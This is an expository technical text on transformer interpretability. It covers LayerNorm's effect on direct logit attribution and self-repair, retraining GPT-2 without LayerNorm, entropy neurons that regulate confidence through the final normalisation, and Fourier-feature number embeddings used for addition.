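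The division by $\sigma(x)$ remains because it is not linear. Multiplying a sum of vectors by a fixed matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector separately and adding the outputs, but LayerNorm does not have this property. For example, (3, −1, −1, −1) is the sum of (2, 0, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 0). With gain 1 and bias 0, LayerNorm turns the first entry of the sum into 1.73. Normalising the two parts separately gives first entries of 1.63 and 1.41, which add up to 3.05.

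### Direct logit attribution and its error

Freezing $\sigma$ at its value on a given run makes the final normalisation linear, so each logit becomes a sum. Let $r$ be the final residual vector, made up of component outputs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $w$ be the column of the folded unembedding for one token. Then

$$\mathrm{logit} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot w}{\sigma(r)} + \text{constant}$$

Direct logit attribution (DLA) treats each term of this sum as the contribution of one component. The true direct effect (DE) is the change in the logit when a researcher subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream, leaves all the other outputs as they were, and calculates the normalisation again:

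$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c \cdot w}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{r \cdot w}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot w}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Suppose the residual stream $r$ is (3, −1, −1, −1), the component $c$ is (2, 0, −1, −1), and the logit is the first entry of the normalised stream.

| Vector | First entry | $\sigma$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream (3, −1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
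| Stream without the component (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

With the divisor frozen at 1.73, the component's attribution is 2 ÷ 1.73 = 1.15, but removing the component lowers the logit by only 0.32. The component supplied two-thirds of the first entry and much of the vector's length, so without it the model divides what is left by a smaller number.

The frozen attributions do add up correctly. The component gets 1.15, the rest of the stream gets 0.58, and the total is the actual logit of 1.73. The true direct effects of the two parts are 0.32 and 0.10, which add up to only 0.42. DLA therefore goes wrong only as a prediction of what removing a component would do. Subtracting one formula from the other shows how wrong:

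$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) - \mathrm{DE}(c) = \left(\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r-c)} - 1\right)\frac{(r-c)\cdot w}{\sigma(r)}$$

The error from treating the scale as constant is the relative change in scale multiplied by the contribution of everything except the removed component, so even a small change in scale can matter. If a head has a frozen attribution of 0.5, the other components contribute 15, and removing the head changes the scale by 2%, the error is 0.3 and the true effect is 0.2.

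In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and calculated direct logit attribution (DLA) and direct effect (DE) for every attention head, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between DLA and DE was 49% of the average size of DE, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a copy of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm, the error was 0%. The algebra guarantees this, because subtracting a head's output doesn't change the divisor in that model.

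The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so it does not mean that a typical head's attribution is off by half. It also applies to a single token's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues used the difference between two names' logits. Other components usually contribute less to this difference than to a single logit, so the formula suggests a smaller absolute error. But a head's effect on the difference may also be smaller, so the percentage error could be higher or lower.

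### Self-repair through the scale

The changed scale also helps explain why ablating an important component can do little damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked on ordinary text for the kind of compensation that the Backup Name Movers provide, called self-repair. They ablated one attention head at a time by substituting its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They defined self-repair as the part of the expected loss that fails to appear:

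$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$, called DLA above, is the head's direct effect with the scale frozen at its original value. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all of this to come from later attention heads and MLP layers, but the final normalisation can produce it alone. Let $S$ be the scale before ablation and $S'$ the scale after it. If no later component responds,

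$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In the worked example, $S/S'$ is 2.45. The smaller divisor raises the existing logit by 2.51 and increases the component's lost contribution from 1.15 to 2.83, so the net change in the logit is −0.32. By the definition above, this counts as 0.84 of self-repair, even though no other component's output changed.

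For this to count as repair, ablation has to shorten the residual vector. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components tend to write in similar directions. Removing an output that points in a similar direction to the residual vector shortens the vector, and an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore its length. They checked this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, on 99% with the head's average output, and on all of them with zeros.

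Pythia-160M runs the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel, so only the final normalisation and unembedding come after a last-layer head. Any self-repair of such a head must therefore come from a change in the normalisation scale. Replacing one such head's output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even where the head had been contributing to it.

The overall share of self-repair that comes from the scale is less certain. On each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the self-repair due to normalisation by the head's original direct effect and capped the result between 0% and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers. Elsewhere they describe this figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair equals half of a head's direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair. The cap also turns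 every negative value into zero, so noise alone could produce a positive average. Rushing and Nanda call the figure directional, not precise.

They advise researchers either to avoid replacing outputs with zeros or to freeze LayerNorm during an ablation. Freezing it prevents a component from looking unimportant merely because LayerNorm has scaled up the rest of the residual stream. Later heads and MLP layers can still compensate for the ablated component, and they account for much of the total self-repair.

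### Retraining GPT-2 with a fixed divisor

In most uses of freezing, each position keeps the standard deviation $\sigma$ that it had on a particular run, so the model's output on that run does not change. Using one value for every token in every text is a much bigger change. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. There, $\sigma$ varies little between most tokens, but it is much larger at the first position and at the markers that separate documents. When he fixed all the $\sigma$ values at once, the model broke and further training could not repair it.

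Fixing the divisors a few at a time worked. After training on about 500 million tokens, which took around two hours on one GPU, Heimersheim had a version of GPT-2 small with no LayerNorm. Its loss on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control trained in the same way with LayerNorm intact. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. On the Pile, the gap was 0.05, which he estimated to be the same as the increase in loss from shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

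Baroni and colleagues, who include Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2 small, they followed these steps, each training step covering about half a million tokens:

1. Train for 20 steps on OpenWebText with every LayerNorm active.
2. Fix the divisor in front of the first block's MLP layer at its current average. Train for two steps, then do the same in the next block, and continue through all 12.
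3. Repeat this for the normalisation in front of the attention layers, first where it feeds the queries and keys, and then where it feeds the values.
4. Fix the divisor of the final normalisation at step 104, and continue training until step 300.

They also added a penalty for differences in $\sigma$ between positions at the final normalisation, because an earlier version without it did not work on the larger models. The finished models keep the centring, gain and bias, but these are linear and can be folded into adjacent weights. GPT-2 XL, the largest size, needed 800 steps and 26 GPU-hours.

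The table lists losses for the original models, a control that had the same amount of training but kept LayerNorm, and the models without LayerNorm. The filtered Pile excludes sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | No LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
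| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the models without LayerNorm do better than the originals, but only because they had extra training on that kind of text. The controls had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, so comparing against them isolates the effect of removing it. On the filtered Pile, GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm is 0.081 worse than the original but only 0.009 worse than the control, so most of the damage came from the extra training. For GPT-2 Small, most of it came from removing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap to the controls, which suggests that LayerNorm gives the model a small benefit that retraining cannot replace.

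### The failure of GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the difference in averages to three of the 10,000 sequences, one from a court opinion and two containing program code. All three include tokens or combinations of tokens that do not appear in OpenWebText, such as tabs and page-break characters. The loss reached millions at some of these positions and stayed very high for many of the tokens that followed.

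A likely reason is that a fixed divisor doesn't limit the size of the logits. Ordinary LayerNorm scales every vector to the same length before applying the gain, which limits the logits for any input. With a fixed divisor, a residual vector 1,000 times longer than usual produces logits about 1,000 times larger, and the model can assign almost all the probability to a wrong token.

A GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm can avoid this failure. Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalisation from the same four models by a different method, gradually blending every LayerNorm into a fixed rescaling at the same time. Their GPT-2 XL with no normalisation had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile, compared with 2.53 for a version that kept only the final normalisation.

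They also give a reason why the final normalisation is the hardest to remove. While it is in place, lengthening the last residual vector has no effect on the logits, so training does not favour longer vectors. Without it, whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, a longer vector makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the length. Kanavalau and colleagues countered this with a penalty that kept the vectors close to a fixed length.

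### Changes inside the retrained models

In GPT-2 and many other transformers, the residual vector at the first token grows far longer than the rest. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one early attention layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, much like the vectors at other positions. An ordinary LayerNorm cancels the extra length before the next layer receives the vector, whereas a fixed divisor would pass it on in full. The penalty on differences in $\sigma$ also discourages long vectors, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the penalty.

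Researchers have linked the long first vector to *attention sinks*, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Baroni and colleagues measured the share of heads in GPT-2 Medium that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. It fell from 55.3% to 45.3% when they removed LayerNorm. Most of the sinks therefore remained after the long vector was gone, so the model must have some other way of identifying the first position.

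The retrained models were also overconfident, and certain neurons that regulate confidence through the final normalisation no longer had any effect. Attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm, despite hopes that it would be. Baroni and colleagues think the retrained models' internals are similar enough to the originals' for them to stand in for the originals in interpretability research, but they advise caution because the similarity is not exact.

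### Whether the original GPT-2 uses LayerNorm to compute

LayerNorm can make a network nonlinear as well as keep numbers at a convenient size. Heimersheim cites toy experiments from 2022 in which it was the only nonlinear step. To see how this works, suppose a linear layer turns a number $s$ into the vector ($s$, −$s$, 1, −1). The mean is zero, so LayerNorm with gain 1 and bias 0 only divides by $\sigma = \sqrt{(s^2+1)/2}$, which depends on $s$.

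| $s$ | First entry after LayerNorm | Third entry after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.34 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

The third entry is large when $s$ is near zero and small when $s$ is far from zero in either direction, which no linear function of $s$ can achieve. The first entry levels off near ±1.41, so if an earlier layer multiplies $s$ by a large number, the entry depends on little more than the sign of $s$. In the toy experiments, a network with hidden layers only three numbers wide combined such operations to separate two intertwined spirals of points. Its only nonlinear step was to divide each vector by approximately its own length.

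These experiments show that normalisation can compute something useful, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses it that way. In the example above, $s$ makes up most of the vector's length. In GPT-2 small, the final stream is a sum of 157 outputs, so a single output will often change $\sigma$ by only a few per cent. LayerNorm is then close to linear in that output. An output could change $\sigma$ much more where it dominates the stream, as at the first token.

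The removal results suggest the opposite, but they have a similar gap, because a model that can learn to do without a part may still have been using it. GPT-2 small, for example, uses its Name Mover heads even though it can choose the right name without them. The models without LayerNorm had even more opportunity to adapt, since training could change every weight over hundreds of millions of tokens. But this was at most about 1% of the original training data, which suggests that anything LayerNorm had been computing was either minor or easy for other parts to take over.

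Heimersheim took his result as evidence that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", though he noted that the original model fails completely if its LayerNorm is linearised without retraining. The 49% attribution error is a reason for more caution, because a method that assumes a fixed scale may give misleading results on the original model even if that model adapts easily to a fixed scale when retrained.

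Baroni and colleagues weakened their claim over successive versions of their paper. In July 2025 they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the NeurIPS workshop version later that year, they claimed only that it was not essential for comparable performance at inference, when a trained model is in use. The 2026 ICLR version limits this claim to "these models" and has a new title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Its abstract reports the same main results. The revised claim fits the evidence better because the experiments test whether a model can do without LayerNorm, not what LayerNorm does in the original model.

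To find out what LayerNorm does in the original model, researchers have to intervene on that model's weights. They have done this with the confidence neurons, for example. Ablating them affects the original GPT-2 Medium but not the version without LayerNorm, so the original uses its final normalisation for at least one purpose.

### Beyond GPT-2

The algebra of frozen attribution and self-repair also applies to RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent models use. The 49% error is specific to GPT-2 small, because it depends on how much each head changes the scale in that model.

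Much less is known about removing normalisation from other models. Baroni and colleagues started work on the Pythia models but ran out of time. In slides for ICLR 2026, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still ask whether removal generalises "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", so it is unclear whether they had finished the Pythia work by then. The training data needed grew more slowly than model size across the four GPT-2 models, which is encouraging for larger ones. But training became less stable as the models grew, and the team did not think they had enough data to establish a scaling law.

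Kanavalau and colleagues provide some evidence from a more modern design. They trained models with RMSNorm and gated MLP layers on simple children's stories and phased out the normalisation during training. Removing every normalisation step except the last raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. The largest model had only 30 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2 small. The study did not test the extreme activations that occur in large modern models, where a fixed divisor would be most likely to fail.

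## Entropy neurons: a mechanism that runs through the last MLP layer and the final normalisation

The confidence neurons that stop working when LayerNorm is removed from GPT-2 are also called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

These neurons are in the last MLP layer, so their output reaches the logits only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Some have unusually large output weights but hardly raise any token's logit relative to the others. This is puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should shrink any that don't help reduce the loss.

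Katz and Belinkov noticed what are now called entropy neurons in GPT-2 in 2023 and suggested that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently, named them, and showed that increasing their activations changes the output entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations does. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons change the entropy.

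### Finding the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. Let $w$ be a neuron's output weights and $u_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. They measured uniformity by the variance, over all 50,257 tokens, of the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w \cdot u_t}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u_t\rVert}\right)$$

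A neuron that strongly promotes a few tokens has a high LogitVar. A low value means the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, possibly zero. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so such a neuron should barely affect the probabilities. A small group of neurons had both a low LogitVar and large weights, and the researchers selected six of them for closer study.

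They then applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This finds 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector pointing that way. Directions with a singular value of zero make up the matrix's null space, and nothing written there can affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect. The six entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

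GPT-2's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and could use every direction, so it is surprising that the model has such a space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes to it. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This fits their hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

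### How a neuron with no direct effect changes the probabilities

A vector in the null space still adds length to the residual stream. This increases the divisor $\sigma$ in the final normalisation, which shrinks every logit.

Suppose the residual stream has four entries and the unembedding reads only the first two, which become the logits of tokens A and B. The stream is (2, 0, −1, −1), and an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 3, −3). LayerNorm has gain 1 and bias 0.

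| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (2, 0, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 2, −4) |
| $\sigma$ | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| Logits of A and B | 1.63 and 0 | 0.82 and 0 |
| Probability of A | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero for both tokens, because it writes nothing to the first two entries. But the neuron doubles $\sigma$, which halves both logits and lowers the probability of A from 0.84 to 0.69. The effect is the same as doubling the temperature, a setting that users can raise to make a model's output more random.

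Lower confidence helps when the model is wrong. The neuron raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.37 if A is the correct next token, but lowers it from 1.81 to 1.18 if B is correct. In this example, the neuron reduces the average loss if A is wrong more than about 23% of the time.

### Measuring the effect with and without a frozen scale

To test whether real entropy neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average value. They calculated the loss twice, first letting the final normalisation respond and then holding its scale at the original value. Let $r$ be the original residual vector, $r'$ the vector after ablation, and $L(r, \sigma)$ the loss when the normalisation divides $r$ by $\sigma$. The two effects, averaged over tokens, are

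$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(r,\sigma(r)) - L(r',\sigma(r'))\big|, \qquad \text{frozen} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(r,\sigma(r)) - L(r',\sigma(r))\big|$$

The second quantity is called the direct effect, but it is measured with the normalisation scale held fixed, as in direct logit attribution. The share of a neuron's effect that depends on changes in the scale is 1 − (direct effect / total effect).

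For GPT-2 small, the researchers used 25,600 tokens of web text to compare the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer. Freezing the normalisation scale left the effect of the random neurons about the same but greatly reduced that of the entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of the total. Across the layer, the neurons that wrote most heavily into the null space also depended most on the scale.

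The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They found entropy neurons in all of them, although they tested the larger models on smaller samples (30 sequences of 256 tokens for LLaMA2 7B). The normalisation scale accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which lacks LayerNorm's centring step, so the mechanism doesn't need that step.

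### When the neurons are active

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and measured the change in loss on each token. With the cap, the model did slightly better where it was already right and much worse where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

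The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident. One experiment used 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by a repeat of the same tokens. Capping the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average over the first copy reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. For short phrases that recur naturally in web text, the reduction was at most 20%.

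They also forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, which reduced the neuron's average activation during repetition from about 9 to 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated text reduced the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, whatever token comes next. For five of the six entropy neurons, including this one, most of the signal did not come directly from the induction heads. Other components probably pass it on, including a head in the last block and the MLP layers in the three blocks before it.

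### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which adjust confidence without using the normalisation scale. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to move towards these frequencies, so a neuron can make the model less confident by pushing its predictions in that direction.

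One token frequency neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens, which suggests that the model would otherwise predict them even more often than their frequency justifies. Token frequency neurons act directly on the logits, so a study can still detect them if it freezes the final normalisation scale. A study that does not examine neurons in the last MLP layer will miss both token frequency neurons and entropy neurons.

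### A test in GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, they should have no effect in a model with a fixed scale. Baroni and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* on three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, a control that kept LayerNorm, and one without LayerNorm. The same three neurons had the highest ratio of weight norm to LogitVar in all three models.

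In the original model, replacing the activations of all three neurons with their averages lowered the output entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed measurably.

This result largely follows from the algebra, but the experiment also shows that retraining did not give these neurons a different role. They kept their large weights and still wrote mostly into the null space, where their output no longer had any effect.

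Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium more confident and less well calibrated. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its top token a probability of 70%. Baroni and colleagues reported these averages, with no values for the Medium control:

| Model | Output entropy | Calibration error |
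|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 (printed as 0.0019) |
| GPT-2 Medium, no LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, no LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The paper gives the calibration error of the original GPT-2 Medium as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The printed value lies outside its own interval and is about a tenth of the value for GPT-2 XL, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error rose by a factor of about 1.8, rather than 18, when the researchers removed LayerNorm.

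The loss of entropy neurons does not explain all of this overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the entropy by about 12%, but ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original model lowered it by only a little over 3%. Other entropy neurons and the extra training may each account for some of the difference. In GPT-2 XL, the control was even more confident than the model without LayerNorm, so extra training alone can lower the entropy.

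Baroni and colleagues also tried to reproduce the overconfidence in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the top three neurons in the control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785. But the losses differed by about 0.06, so removing LayerNorm must have had other effects. The researchers suggest that attention and MLP layers may handle uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size.

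The results for GPT-2 XL are unclear. An appendix describes the original XL as an exception because ablating its top three neurons raised confidence instead of lowering it. But ablation also raised confidence in GPT-2 Medium, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

### What a frozen scale hides

Researchers who freeze the final normalisation will find that entropy neurons contribute almost nothing to any logit, and may conclude that the neurons are unimportant. They will then miss part of how the model sets its confidence and limits its loss when it is wrong. They may also misread changes in a logit difference. In the four-entry example, the difference between A and B fell from 1.63 to 0.82 although nothing new favoured B. In the name-prediction task, a change in scale could also account for part of a change in the logit difference, even if the Name Mover heads copied the names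 as before.

Conclusions about which token the model ranks highest are much safer. Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order, and Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B rarely changed the top prediction. The ranking can still change if a neuron's output lies slightly outside the null space. It can also change because LayerNorm's learned bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, and that amount matters more as the rest of the logit shrinks.

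### Later tests in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output in the null space. They did not require large weights, because the neurons that met these criteria in Llama-3-8B had smaller weights than the rest. Large weights, which first drew attention to entropy neurons in GPT-2, are therefore an unreliable sign of them in at least one newer model.

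One test of these neurons used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from its training, or give some other answer. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages changed which kind of answer the model gave on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. This effect was still larger than that of at least 98% of random sets of neurons in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, compared with 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B.

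Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. Their evidence is mixed. Ablating these neurons made Llama-3-8B switch to copying on 6.2% of the prompts where it had originally neither copied nor answered from training, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But when GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Llama-3-8B had originally answered from training, ablating entropy neurons caused fewer switches to copying than ablating random ones.

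Larger interventions can change far more answers. Fixing the Llama-3-8B neurons near the top of their usual range changed the category of 99.5% of answers. Rescaling alone cannot do this, because Llama-3-8B's final normalisation has no bias term. The likely cause is the small part of the neurons' output outside the null space, which could dominate the logits once the neurons have shrunk everything else. The finding that rankings barely change therefore applies to replacing activations with their averages, and may not hold for stronger interventions.

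*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It reports that both have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference. This conclusion is too strong because the comparison covers only weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights could still be more or less active after further training. The search also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, which could exclude the relevant ones in models like Llama-3-8B.

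*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies circuits that inflate the confidence models express in words, and reports that intervening on a few of their components greatly improves calibration. These results do not test entropy neurons, because a model can write that it is 95% sure of an answer whatever the entropy of its next-token predictions.

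## Token embeddings in models that add numbers

Many circuit studies don't analyse the embedding matrix, the lookup table at the input end of a transformer. It gives a token such as "15" the same starting row of numbers whatever the rest of the prompt contains. A circuit is supposed to explain how a model combines information, and the combining starts only when attention moves information between positions. Researchers therefore tend to treat the embeddings as a circuit's input, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of name prediction.

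The way an embedding table represents tokens affects what later layers can easily do with them. Addition is a good example, because researchers have traced number embeddings through whole calculations.

### Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The main model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and no LayerNorm. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

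The researchers applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix. This measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. Nearly all of the matrix consisted of waves at just six frequencies. At each frequency $k$, the embedding places a number $a$ on a circle, at the point

$$\big(\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

To add two numbers, the model then has to add their angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with two standard identities:

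$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. In 4 + 8 modulo 10, for example, each step of 1 is a 36° turn around the circle.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31. The second gives (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95. These are the cosine and sine of 72°, which is the angle for 2. To choose an answer, the output weights give each candidate $c$ the score

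$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = 0.31\cos(36°c) + 0.95\sin(36°c)$$

The score is 1 for the correct answer, 2. It is 0.81 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 7, which is on the opposite side of the circle from 2.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the candidate answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The model adds the scores from several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

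Multiplying sines by cosines requires a nonlinear step. Two of the attention heads provide part of it. Their attention weights and the vectors they copy both vary as waves, and each head multiplies the two together. The other two heads seem mainly to enlarge the embedding's waves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow simple products of waves at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

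The neurons' activations rose and fell periodically with the two inputs because the embedding represented the numbers as waves. Studying the neurons alone would have revealed this pattern but not its cause. The embedding used six frequencies, but the later layers used only five of them, so studying the embedding alone would have suggested one too many. Removing any of those five from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing other frequencies did not increase it.

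### Addition in pretrained GPT-2

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so it is less obvious why a language model would represent numbers on circles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found similar waves in GPT-2 XL's embeddings, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and a wave with period 10 tracks the last digit.

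"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers no greater than 260, and the model reached 99.74% accuracy on test questions. The paper then multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix to see which numbers it favoured. Some outputs favoured all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others favoured all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number, such as all the even numbers. Together they can identify the answer, because an estimate that is correct to within 4 leaves only one candidate ending in 8.

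Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering each layer's output. One filter removed slow waves (those with periods above about 10), which carry the approximate size of the answer, and the other removed fast waves, which carry remainders.

| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP layers | 35.89% | 98.10% |
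| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but was wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it made errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly approximate the answer and attention layers mainly determine its remainder.

The first half of this conclusion has stronger support than the second. Removing fast waves from the MLP layers raised the error rate from 0.26% to 1.90%, a small drop in accuracy but a sevenfold increase in errors. Removing them from attention alone left accuracy above 75%, but removing them from both brought it down to 27%. The MLP layers must therefore help compute remainders, at least when attention can't.

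### Transplanting the embeddings

To find out what pretraining contributes, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on addition alone. It reached 94.44% accuracy. Its embeddings showed no strong high-frequency waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached only 53.95%.

They then gave GPT-2 small its pretrained token embeddings, froze them, and trained everything else from random weights. The model learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy with all five random seeds, up from just over half without the pretrained embeddings. The improvement came from a part of the model that circuit studies often treat as a passive input.

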